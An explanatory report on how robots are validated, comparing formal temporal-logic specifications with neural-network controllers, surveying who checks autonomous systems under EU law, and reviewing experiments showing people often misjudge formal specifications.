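# Who validates robots, and what training they need for formal specifications and for neural networks

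## What does it mean to validate a robot?

Validating a robot means judging whether it will behave as its users, and the other people it affects, need it to. The validator, who may or may not be a trained engineer, has to do this before the robot takes on a task and again whenever its behaviour changes. *STL*, short for "signal temporal logic", is a 2024 paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues. It describes a future in which people reprogramme robots at home or on a farm to suit their own purposes, and so have to judge for themselves whether the result is safe.

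The validator judges the robot's policy, or controller, which is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action. Engineers can write a policy by hand or let a computer learn it from examples. It may be a formal specification, a set of requirements in a logical language where every expression has exactly one meaning. Or it may be a neural network, a large array of numbers (weights) that a training process has adjusted until the robot performs well. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, an earlier Lincoln Laboratory paper with the same short title, distinguish the two by what their numbers mean. Most or all of the numbers in a formal specification stand for something a person can name, such as a distance or a time limit. The weights in a deep network have no such meaning, or have it only near the layers where data enter and leave.

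### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that the output of each stage of development meets the written requirements for that stage, and they validate it by checking that the finished product does what its users need and serves the purpose they have for it. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers take this distinction from standard 1012 of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and computer engineers. The core definition has hardly changed since the 1998 edition they cite, though the current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August, covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

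An older edition from IEEE (2005) defines verification as gathering evidence that the software conforms to its requirements, follows the relevant standards and completes each stage of development properly. It defines validation as gathering evidence that the software meets the system requirements assigned to it, solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use. Solving the right problem includes modelling physical laws correctly and making proper assumptions about the system. The two definitions overlap, since both include conformance to requirements. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that other fields define validation differently, and that some people doubt verification and validation are distinct activities.

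Still, verification and validation require different information. Verification compares a system with a written requirement. Once both exist, a computer can often make the comparison by simulation or mathematical proof, and the result does not depend on who wanted the robot or why. The result of validation does, which is why Hurley and colleagues call it "an inherently human-centered process of value alignment". Suppose the written requirement is that a delivery robot arrive within ten minutes, and the robot does so by driving through a playground. It passes verification, but nobody can say whether it passes validation without knowing what the customer and the parents at the playground would accept.

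### How often the requirements are at fault

Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software safety for nearly 40 years, argued in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She wrote that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. If she is right, formal verification would have prevented none of them, because a system can fully meet a bad requirement.

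Other people's counts show the same pattern, though less strongly. In the NASA study *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. She attributed 40% to missing code, caused by unanticipated situations and missing requirements, and 16% to traditional programming errors. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, it found that the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% and design and implementation in 15%. HSE's 2003 booklet *Out of control* repeats this analysis unchanged from 1995.

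Part of the gap between Prokop's sixteen per cent and Leveson's none comes from how each classifies an accident. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed on its maiden flight in 1996 after a number overflowed in its navigation software, and Prokop counts the loss as a programming error. Leveson points out that the same software had been safe in Ariane 4, so the danger came from putting it into a different rocket. The Patriot missile battery's failure in 1991 is harder to classify as anything but a programming error. Its rounding error grew the longer it ran, until it missed an incoming Scud that killed 28 soldiers. Missing code is also not quite the same as a missing requirement. When F-22 fighters ran into trouble at the International Date Line in 2007, Prokop asks whether the way to prevent it would have been a written requirement about date lines or a more realistic test.

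"Virtually all" therefore looks too strong. But in both counts, missing or inadequate requirements outnumber coding faults by more than two to one, and verification alone does not catch errors in the requirements.

### How a specification describes behaviour over time

Robots act over time, so engineers often write their specifications in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. Signal temporal logic (STL), which the Lincoln Laboratory papers use, describes measured quantities and explicit time limits. Its smallest unit is a predicate, a comparison that is either true or false at each moment, such as "the distance to the opponent is greater than 1". In general form a predicate is f(x(t)) > a, where x(t) is the signal at time t, f is some quantity computed from it and a is a threshold. The ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine predicates,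 and temporal operators place them in time. Two operators are enough for the examples here:

- **G[a,b] φ**, "globally", means always within an interval. It holds at time t if φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b.
- **F[a,b] φ**, "finally", means at some point within an interval. It holds at time t if φ is true at one or more moments from t+a to t+b.

F and G can each be rewritten in terms of the other. A robot reaches the goal at some point in an interval exactly when it does not stay away from the goal throughout, so F[a,b] φ is the same as ¬G[a,b] ¬φ. Hurley and colleagues describe a third operator, "until", but leave it out of their study for simplicity.

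Anyone who knows the symbols can put such a formula into English, but that does not make its purpose obvious. Siu and colleagues reproduce what they call a simple case from work on software that infers rules from data. It requires that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some point from 473 to 491. Every clause is exact, but a reader may still have little idea what the machine would do.

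Most robot tasks combine requirements of safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and engineers usually write it with G. Liveness means that the robot eventually gets the task done, which calls for F. A validator has to check both, because it is easy to achieve either one alone. A robot that never leaves a safe starting square is perfectly safe and useless, while one that charges straight at its goal may arrive on time having run someone over. (Logicians strictly reserve "liveness" for requirements with no deadline. Siu and colleagues apply the word more loosely, to reaching a flag and bringing it home in a game, and the looser sense is the useful one here.)

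### A worked example

Take a robot on a grid. Its user wants it to reach a goal within 30 steps and never to come within one square of an opponent, and the opponents stand still. Hurley and colleagues set this task in an experiment on how well people judge specifications. Suppose an engineer writes the following rule for the robot:

F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,20](distance to opponent > 1)

In English, the formula means that the robot is at the goal at some step from 0 to 30, and is more than one square from any opponent at every step from 0 to 20. At first glance, this resembles what the user asked for. We can now consider one trajectory, a complete sequence of states that the robot might pass through.

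| Steps | Distance to nearest opponent | At goal? | Under the rule | Under the user's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 2 or more | No | Distance requirement met | Acceptable |
| 21–24 | 2 or more | No | No distance requirement | Acceptable |
| 25 | 1 | No | No distance requirement | Caught: unacceptable |
| 26–27 | 2 or more | No | No distance requirement | Already failed |
| 28 | 2 or more | Yes | Goal requirement met | Already failed |

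The trajectory obeys the rule at every step but violates the intent at step 25. This counterexample shows that the rule is invalid. Verification would not have caught the mistake, because a robot that moved this way would pass any check against the rule as written.

Siu and colleagues' general criterion is that a specification is valid if and only if every plan that satisfies it leads to success. Let T be all the trajectories that the rule allows on a given map, and A all those that the user would accept. The rule is valid when T ⊆ A, meaning that the user would accept every trajectory it allows. One bad trajectory therefore proves the rule invalid, but a good one doesn't prove it valid, because the invalid rule above also allows plenty of good trajectories, including every run in which the robot happens to keep its distance after step 20. Hurley and colleagues applied this asymmetry in part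 of their study by requiring some participants to produce one losing trajectory before calling a rule invalid, or three winning ones before calling it valid. The researchers note that three winning trajectories are not an exhaustive search.

No one could check every possible trajectory by hand, either. A robot that can stay put or move in four directions has 5³⁰ possible sequences of moves over 30 steps, about 9 × 10²⁰, before walls rule some out. With a formal specification, a validator doesn't have to go through them one by one. They can notice that the distance requirement ends at step 20 while the robot may still be moving until step 30, and then ask what could go wrong in between. Changing the 20 to a 30 fixes this for every trajectory, provided the run ends at step 30. The Lincoln Laboratory experiments tested whether people actually notice such gaps in a specification.

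Validity also depends on where the robot works. On a map with no opponents, the faulty rule is harmless. On a map where the goal lies 40 steps away, no trajectory can satisfy the rule, so T is empty and the condition T ⊆ A holds trivially. Siu and colleagues also count that case as invalid, which makes sense because a robot with no permissible plan is useless. A rule can also be valid but stricter than necessary. A rule that kept the robot more than three squares from every opponent would still guarantee success wherever it left a route open, but it would exclude many routes the user would accept.

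A computer could do the validator's job in a game this small. The intent is simple enough to write as its own formula, and software could then compare the two formulas and find where they differ. Hurley and colleagues chose a simple intent so that each answer would be objectively right or wrong. In their study, it stands in for wishes that are much harder to codify, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Even if those wishes were written as a formula, somebody would still have to judge whether it captured what people meant. As Leveson puts it, formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

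### The same robot on a neural network

If a neural network steers the robot instead, it receives the positions of the robot, the goal and the opponents at each step and uses its weights to compute a move. The network may have the same fault, a tendency to stray too close to opponents late in the run, but none of its weights is a 20 that should be a 30. Because there is no rule to read, the validator has to watch rollouts, which are single runs of the policy in simulation or on the real robot.

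Validating the network might even be easier than validating the specification on one fixed map. If the opponents stand still and the network always produces the same move in the same situation, the robot has only one trajectory from a given start, and the validator can check it with one rollout. The specification allows a vast number of trajectories on the same map. But few people want a robot for a single map. If an opponent is moved by one square, the network receives an input that the validator has never seen it handle. With noisy sensors or moving opponents, even the same starting position can lead to different runs.

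So the validator sees only a sample, and seeing no failures in it is weak evidence that the robot is reliable. If the robot fails in 1% of the situations it will meet in use, a validator who watches 100 rollouts drawn at random from those situations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. Even this generously assumes that the validator can sample at random from future working conditions. Leveson, writing about software in general, observes that simulation covers only what the engineers thought of, and that autonomous cars have had accidents on real roads despite billions of simulated cases. The number of possible states also soon exceeds what any test programme can cover. One estimate for TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, was 10⁴⁰ states.

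As with the specification, one rollout in which the robot is caught shows that the network's policy is unacceptable in that situation, but no number of clean rollouts shows that it is acceptable in situations nobody tried. The validator learns less from a network's failure, though. The trajectory that went wrong at step 25 showed which number in the specification needed changing. A failed rollout from the network shows one situation where the policy goes wrong, but the network has no line to correct, and the rollout doesn't show how many similar situations share the fault.

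Engineers can also combine the two approaches by writing a formal specification and then testing, or in some cases proving, that a network meets it. This verification is useful, but someone still has to validate the specification, because a network that provably satisfied the faulty rule above could still be caught at step 25.

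## Who checks autonomous systems today?

Several people check a robot between its design and its daily use, and they work from different information. The developer's engineers test it while they build it. Some products need approval from an outside organisation before sale, and public authorities can inspect them later. Once the robot is in use, operators supervise it and its owner may reprogramme it, often without having seen a specification or a test report.

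Two European Union laws set duties for many of these people. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most robots and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems of all kinds and sets its strictest rules for those it classes as high-risk. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and on deployers, who use one in their work.

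| Who checks | What they see | What they decide | Independence from the developer | Qualification the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test engineers | Requirements, code or weights, simulations, logs | Whether the robot is ready for the next stage | None | The employer decides |
| Independent verification and validation team | The developer's documents and its own tests | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims | Separate staff, management and budget in the strictest form | No licence or examination in IEEE 1012 |
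| Third-party assessor | Technical documentation, test results, sometimes the machine | Whether the product meets the legal requirements for sale | Separate organisation with no part in the design | Suitable training and knowledge, in general terms |
| Regulator's engineers | Documents on request, incident reports, the product itself | Whether to order changes or take the product off the market | Public authority | General expertise in AI, under the AI Act |
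| Test operators | The running robot and a test plan | When to step in or stop the run | Usually none | Depends on the sector |
| Operators and supervisors | The running robot, its alarms and instructions | Whether to use, override or stop it | Work for the firm that uses the robot | "Necessary" competence and training, under the AI Act |
| End users who reprogramme the robot | The programming interface and the robot's behaviour | Whether the new behaviour is what they want | Independent of the developer, but checking their own work | None |

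### Developers, independent teams and test operators

Developers do much of the checking by hand. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) describes how engineers test the software that flies small drones. To find out whether a search-and-rescue drone can follow a missing person through a forested canyon, an engineer has to set up the terrain, the wind and the loss of satellite positioning in a simulator, run the mission, and work out from the logs what happened. Each simulator has its own formats, so the engineer has to rewrite the scenario to use a second one. Interpreting the logs requires knowledge of the aircraft, because the same measurements can have different causes depending on the phase of the mission and the controller's mode.

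In interviews with Agrawal and colleagues, practitioners estimated that automating set-up and analysis could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%. The researchers do not report how many people they interviewed, and they have not yet measured the saving. *AutonomyLens* is their early design for a system in which a large language model drafts scenarios, explains failures and proposes further tests. They want developers to review everything it produces, since a language model's output can include made-up explanations and wrong diagnoses that sound certain. Engineers using such a system would need a different skill, because they would write fewer tests and spend more time judging the ones the model generates.

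*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, covers a wider range of robots in eleven case studies. One is about a robot that grasps space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements for the existing system and checked them partly by mathematical proof. They also used runtime monitors, programs that watch a running system and report when it breaks a requirement. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers planted. But requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware, and reading the specification would not have revealed those limits.

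Most of the eleven systems are research projects or prototypes, and machine learning is not central to eight of them. They are therefore weak evidence about who checks learned controllers in industry. One exception is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the control system, and a person supervises the whole mission.

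People who build a robot are likely to rely on the same assumptions when they test it. IEEE 1012, the standard that defines verification and validation, therefore describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development, managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what they examine and how, and financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. A team can have one kind without the others. For example, engineers from another department may have taken no part in the design, but the design's project manager may still pay for their time.

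But being independent doesn't make a reviewer competent, and IEEE 1012 doesn't require the people who do this work to hold a licence or pass an examination. An outside reviewer who cannot read temporal logic would miss the gap after step 20 in the grid robot's rule as easily as the engineer who wrote the rule.

Test operators watch the robot and decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to stop it. Some sectors train them formally, as companies do with the test drivers of automated cars. Supervisors do a similar job once the robot is in service, but how fast they must act varies greatly. At the workshop Farrell and colleagues describe, a group rated its case studies from 0 to 5 on how quickly a person would have to take over. Some scored 5 and others 1 or 2. The group calls its ratings subjective, but a spread this wide suggests that a single qualification for "robot supervisor" would be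 hard to write.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

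Article 26 leaves the content of the training almost entirely open. It specifies no subject, number of hours or test, and it lets deployers decide how to organise the oversight that the provider's instructions call for. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of controller. Someone supervising a robot that follows written rules needs the same "necessary" competence as someone supervising a neural network, even though only the rules can be read. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, claims that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have met the duty. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, but the wording of Article 26 gives firms little else to check their compliance against.

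Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on training. Article 4 used to require firms to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Firms must now take measures that support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes this as closer to an obligation of means than one of result. A firm could therefore comply by running a course, even if some attendees learned very little.

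### The separate rules for machinery

The Omnibus made a larger change for robots. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's annex of product laws, so most of the Act, including Articles 14, 26 and 31, no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Act can still apply to robots used for a purpose listed in Annex III.

The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it adopts under powers the law gives it. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's amending regulation specifies which parts of the AI Act the delegated acts must reflect, including the requirements for system design, such as Article 14, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

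Article 26 is not on that list, so although the manufacturer of a robot with a learned safety function will have to make human oversight possible, the amendment does not oblige the Commission to require that the person overseeing the robot be competent. Employers have general duties under workplace safety law to train people who use machines, but those duties were not written with neural networks in mind.

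The change was contentious. Caroli reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products from the AI Act, including toys and medical devices, because they are already heavily regulated and the Act would duplicate existing rules. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, says the machinery amendment was presented at short notice and long remained in dispute. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments of a safety component under AI law and the complete machine under machinery law.

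Critics think this convenience will make workers less safe. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published in August 2026, argues that machines have entered a "two-year limbo" without equivalent legal safeguards. But the AI Act's rules for other regulated products don't apply until August 2028 either, which weakens the complaint about timing. The Machinery Regulation also has relevant rules, including a requirement from January 2027 that machines with self-evolving behaviour record data on their safety-related decisions.

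The complaint about content is stronger. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can show conformity by following standards written for the AI Act. But Social Europe argues that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee, and no one yet knows what the delegated acts will guarantee. EUROGIP likewise expects the effect to depend on how the acts are worded.

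### Outside assessors and regulators

Manufacturers may assess many kinds of machine themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six higher-risk categories that require an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

Two factory robots that stop when a person comes near may be checked differently if one follows a handwritten rule that compares a measured distance with a threshold and the other uses a neural network to recognise people in a camera image. The robot with the network may need an outside assessor when the other does not. This requirement concerns safety functions, so it probably doesn't apply if the network only plans the movements of the arm, even a heavy one, and an ordinary sensor does the stopping.

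It is also unclear which networks count as self-evolving. A company article, *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025), points out that the Machinery Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. The term could cover only systems that keep learning while in use, or it could also include a network that engineers trained once and then froze. According to the article, the legal meaning extends well beyond what many technologists would assume.

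Governments authorise organisations called notified bodies to carry out these outside assessments. Both laws require them to be independent of the companies whose products they assess. The Machinery Regulation uses the standard wording of EU product law on competence, which requires sound technical and vocational training and satisfactory knowledge of the assessments. Article 31 of the AI Act, in application since August 2025, goes further by requiring a notified body to have staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and of the Act's requirements, but neither law sets a syllabus.

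The Omnibus added a list of codes to the AI Act, and this list is the closest EU law comes to separating logical specifications from learned controllers. An organisation that wants to assess high-risk AI must use the codes to state which kinds it can handle. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, and would presumably include a controller that follows a formal specification. Machine learning has five codes, four for different types of data and one for systems that learn from their environment. Generative AI has its own code, and so do emerging technologies such as AI agents.

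The stated aim is for notified bodies to be fully competent in the systems they assess. But the list doesn't specify what an assessor must know under each code, and it has no code for machinery. If a surgical robot contains high-risk AI, its assessor needs a designation under these codes, because medical devices remain under the AI Act. A factory robot's assessor doesn't need one, even if both robots use the same kind of neural network.

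Regulators' engineers usually get involved later, when they ask for documents, receive an incident report or inspect a product on the market. The AI Act requires national authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, but again does not define that understanding. Some sectors have their own arrangements. For example, aviation authorities let approved engineers at manufacturers make certain findings on their behalf, and nuclear regulators send inspectors into plants.

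Regulators, workers and accident investigators also need different kinds of explanation, so a test report written for one may be of little use to the others. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a regulator will want to know whether the developers tested enough and whether the simplifications in their models were reasonable. A worker who shares a task with the robot needs to know how its actions fit with their own. After an accident, investigators need to trace what the robot did and where the fault lay.

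### Can end users be validators?

Hurley and colleagues argue that end users will have to validate robots, because a central update or the owner may change a robot's policy after sale. An engineer couldn't realistically visit every time someone gave a household robot a new task.

In an experiment in a sensor-filled house at the University of Hertfordshire, a domestic robot called Care-O-bot follows sets of rules that define its behaviours, and users can build new behaviours from existing actions. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers examined the robot's decision-making with model checking, in which software explores the states that a model of the system can reach, and provided verification support for behaviours that users created. Such software can warn an owner that a new behaviour breaks a stated property. Someone still has to state the right property for everyone in the house,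 including children who had no say in buying the robot.

Regulated sectors leave the judgement to qualified staff. DAISY, a prototype for robot-assisted triage in hospital emergency departments, uses rules specified by clinicians to suggest diagnoses and tests. A clinician makes the final judgement, and DAISY's designers intended its reasoning to be open to examination. For a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, people set the goals of each mission and are responsible for supervising safety. The design also includes a safety system that is physically separate from the robot's controller. The nuclear industry currently makes limited use of AI because developers struggle to show that it is safe for a specific operation.

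Relying on qualified staff also has a drawback. Farrell and colleagues note that DAISY's constraints left out patients, technicians and other clinicians, and that nobody had yet evaluated it with real patients. Any of these people might object to something that the clinicians who specified the rules took for granted. Farrell and colleagues also warn that non-experts often misunderstand what machine learning components can do, and recommend involving technical experts while the requirements are being drafted. Both points favour involving more kinds of people, which is harder to arrange for a household robot than for a hospital one.

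There is little evidence that end users are good at validating robots, even if they need to do it. Hurley and colleagues recruited mostly volunteers from the general public, plus a few experts in formal methods, to resemble the likely users of reprogrammable robots. In a simple grid game, participants judged 65% of the specifications correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

Some people also object that it is unfair to ask operators to check these systems. Social Europe gives the hypothetical example of a forklift driver whose vehicle has an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes just in time. The driver had no warning and has no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, and no training could make up for that missing record. Social Europe concludes that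 responsibility should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology.

Letting owners and experts each judge what they know best would resolve part of the dispute. An owner is the best authority on whether a robot's behaviour suits the household. A qualified assessor is more likely to see what a rule permits, or which conditions a network hasn't been tested in. A manufacturer could have qualified people validate a set of limits on speed, force and working area, and let owners choose freely within them. Care-O-bot's ready-made actions work a little like this. But harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. A robot might safely carry hot soup or hurry to the door when the bell rings, but scald a child if it does both at once. The manufacturer may never learn that an owner has combined these actions.

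EU law covers companies that modify autonomous systems much more than private owners who do so. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A homeowner who reprogrammes a robot would need much the same information. But the Act does not count private users as deployers, and Article 25 is not among the articles that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. These rules do not require the owner to be competent or entitle them to the developer's evidence.

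## How well can people judge a robot from its formal specification?

In a 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge short formal specifications for a robot playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether a robot that followed the specification exactly would always win. On average, they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first experiment of its kind to include people with no training in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. The result contradicted a common claim in that field, that a formal specification makes a robot interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it will behave.

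### The capture-the-flag experiment

The researchers recruited members of the public through MIT's pool of volunteers for behavioural research, and emailed formal methods groups to find experts. Everyone first learned the rules of the game and the STL symbols, and answered practice questions with feedback. Participants earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the most correct answers.

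Each participant then judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map of the grid and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which appeared on only some of the maps and never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan it allows wins the game.
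- The specification is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The specification is invalid, because it allows a plan in which blue loses.

Suppose a specification made blue keep its distance from red agents on the way to the flag but not on the way home. If a red agent stood near a possible route home, the third answer would be correct. Many plans would still win, and a participant who thought of one of those first could easily miss the plans that would not.

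Participants saw specifications in three formats: STL formulas, English text and decision trees. The text version translated every symbol, put each statement on its own line and indented the nested parts. The decision trees were charts of yes-or-no questions, the format that some programs produce when they learn STL rules from data. Each specification was short enough to fit in a paragraph, with 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that real systems have far longer sets of rules.

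The participants did better than random guessing among the three answers, which would score 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50% and beaten the typical participant. That person would also have approved every dangerous rule, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a validator's usefulness. The three-way question was also stricter than a real decision about whether to use a robot. Rejecting an invalid specification for the wrong reason counted as a wrong answer, although in practice the rejection would have kept the robot switched off.

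Some people were much better at this than others. If every participant had had the same 45% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the actual standard deviation was more than twice that.

### Which factors mattered

Siu and colleagues expected people to do better if they knew more about formal methods, had more education, saw something other than a raw formula, or judged a simpler specification. They tested these factors together, along with age and whether the specification was valid. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if the factor made no difference.

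| Factor | What varied | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the specification | Half valid, half invalid | Higher for valid ones (p < 0.001) |
| Familiarity with formal methods | Self-rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers sometimes lowered | Higher with familiarity (p < 0.001) |
| Education | Less than high school to doctorate | Significant in the joint analysis (p = 0.014) but not on its own (p = 0.079) |
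| Format | Formula, text or tree | None detected |
| Complexity | Number of symbols and levels of nesting | None detected |
| Age | Adults only | None detected |

The researchers lowered some of the self-ratings of familiarity with formal methods because a few participants had confused formal logic with everyday arithmetic. Familiarity helped only modestly. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks, and scores still varied widely among people who knew formal methods.

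Surprisingly, participants were no more accurate with the text version, although they found it easiest to work with and several commented that it was closer to natural language. The text version had no unfamiliar symbols, so symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants presumably still had difficulty working out everything that the rules allowed. If a company translated its robot's rules into plain English, its customers might prefer them but be no better at spotting a dangerous rule.

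Complexity may still matter, despite the results in the table. Participants made slightly more errors on the more complex specifications, although the trend was not statistically significant. Even the most complex specifications were simple compared with the rules a real mobile robot needs. Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have masked the effect of complexity.

### Affirmation bias

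Participants were much better at recognising valid specifications than dangerous ones, which allowed blue to lose. Correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones for valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82), but incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones for dangerous specifications (d = −1.12). Cohen's d here is the difference between the average numbers of correct and incorrect answers, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is a large difference.

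Siu and colleagues call this tendency to judge a specification valid, whether or not it is, an affirmation bias. It is worrying in a validator because accepting a bad specification can put a robot with a dangerous fault into someone's home, while rejecting a good one wastes only a few hours of an engineer's time. And if a person accepts good and bad specifications equally often, their approval is no evidence that a specification is good.

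The researchers offer more than one explanation. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative information than positive information and tend to prefer things as they are. Participants may also have been satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Someone who answers "valid" after finding one winning plan has skipped the harder part of the task, looking for losing plans. Siu and colleagues did not record how people reasoned, so they can't say which explanation is right. If participants were satisficing, it might help to make people look for a losing plan before they answer. The same laboratory tried a version of this in 2024.

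Participants also could not have known that half the specifications were invalid. If they assumed that most rules work, as a customer reasonably might, they would have leaned towards "valid" for that reason alone. The same assumption would make them look far more accurate in ordinary use. If 95% of the specifications a validator sees are valid, someone who approves them all is 95% accurate but catches none of the invalid ones. Siu and colleagues note that real users will have some sense of how often their system's rules are valid, and that nobody yet knows how this would interact with the bias.

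### Confidence and expertise

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the researchers describe the difference (d = 0.09) as negligible in practice, so the ratings could not have been used to identify which judgements needed rechecking.

Thirteen of the 62 participants had a familiarity rating of 4 or 5 for formal methods. They were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 showed a detectable difference, though again a very small one (d = 0.12).

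The participants who knew formal methods were very confident even when they were mistaken. This does not establish that experts are worse than novices at knowing when they are wrong, because with only 13 people in the group, the analysis would probably have missed a difference as small as the one among the novices. Even so, an employer looking for someone with the "necessary competence" to oversee a robot, as the AI Act will require in some cases, should be wary of choosing whoever seems surest of their answers.

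### A claim that researchers rarely tested

Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues looked for evidence behind the claim that formal specifications are interpretable. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 38 references from 2012 to 2022, of which 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach, but none used that research in its proposed method. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

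This was a single search of one database, limited to temporal logic, so it will have missed some studies. Even so, zero out of 25 is striking for a claim that often appeared in titles and abstracts. Siu's explanation to MIT News was that researchers confuse a precise meaning with an understandable one. He and his colleagues recommended that the field stop making the broad claim until it had much more specific evidence.

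*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, still claims that formal methods could systematically provide interpretability for robots that run on neural networks. Citing a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on imitation learning, it also states that a reward function (a score that guides a robot's training) learned as a formal specification can be "significantly more interpretable" than one stored in a neural network. The survey reports no test with human readers, and it doesn't cite Siu and colleagues' experiment or any of the earlier studies of how people read specifications.

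The comparison with neural networks may well be correct, but a formula can be far easier to read than thousands of weights and still be too hard for most people to validate. Most of what Manganaris and colleagues recommend doesn't depend on human readers, because a computer does the training and the checking. But readers matter a great deal in specification mining, another technique in the survey. There, software infers the specification from recorded behaviour or informal descriptions, so there may be no human author who knows what it was supposed to mean.

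Researchers who do consult readers don't always test their understanding. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a system in which a large language model writes specifications for computer programs. Seventeen graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated how much each specification helped them understand a program and how well it captured the program's purpose. They gave the system's specifications ratings similar to those of the reference specifications. These ratings are encouraging about readers' impressions, but they don't measure comprehension. In the 2023 experiment, participants preferred the text format but were no more accurate with it, and the experts among them were confident in wrong answers.

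Language models can now turn an engineer's English into LTL that follows the rules of the notation, but it is hard for someone without expertise in formal methods to tell whether the formula means what the engineer meant. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this problem and proposes short explanations that link each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and drawings that lay the formula out along a timeline. Either might help. The 2023 results are a reason to test them on people first, since an English translation made no detectable difference there and the experts struggled too.

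### Earlier studies of trained readers

Before 2023, researchers had studied only people with some training in formal methods. Much of the early work used Z, a language for describing software with set theory and logic. In the 1990s a group at the University of Hertfordshire asked whether people make the same mistakes in formal notation that psychologists had found in everyday language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) set out a plan for a series of experiments in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*. In its initial investigation, *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, the group found that people make many of the same errors when a specification makes the logic explicit as they do when ordinary language leaves it implicit.

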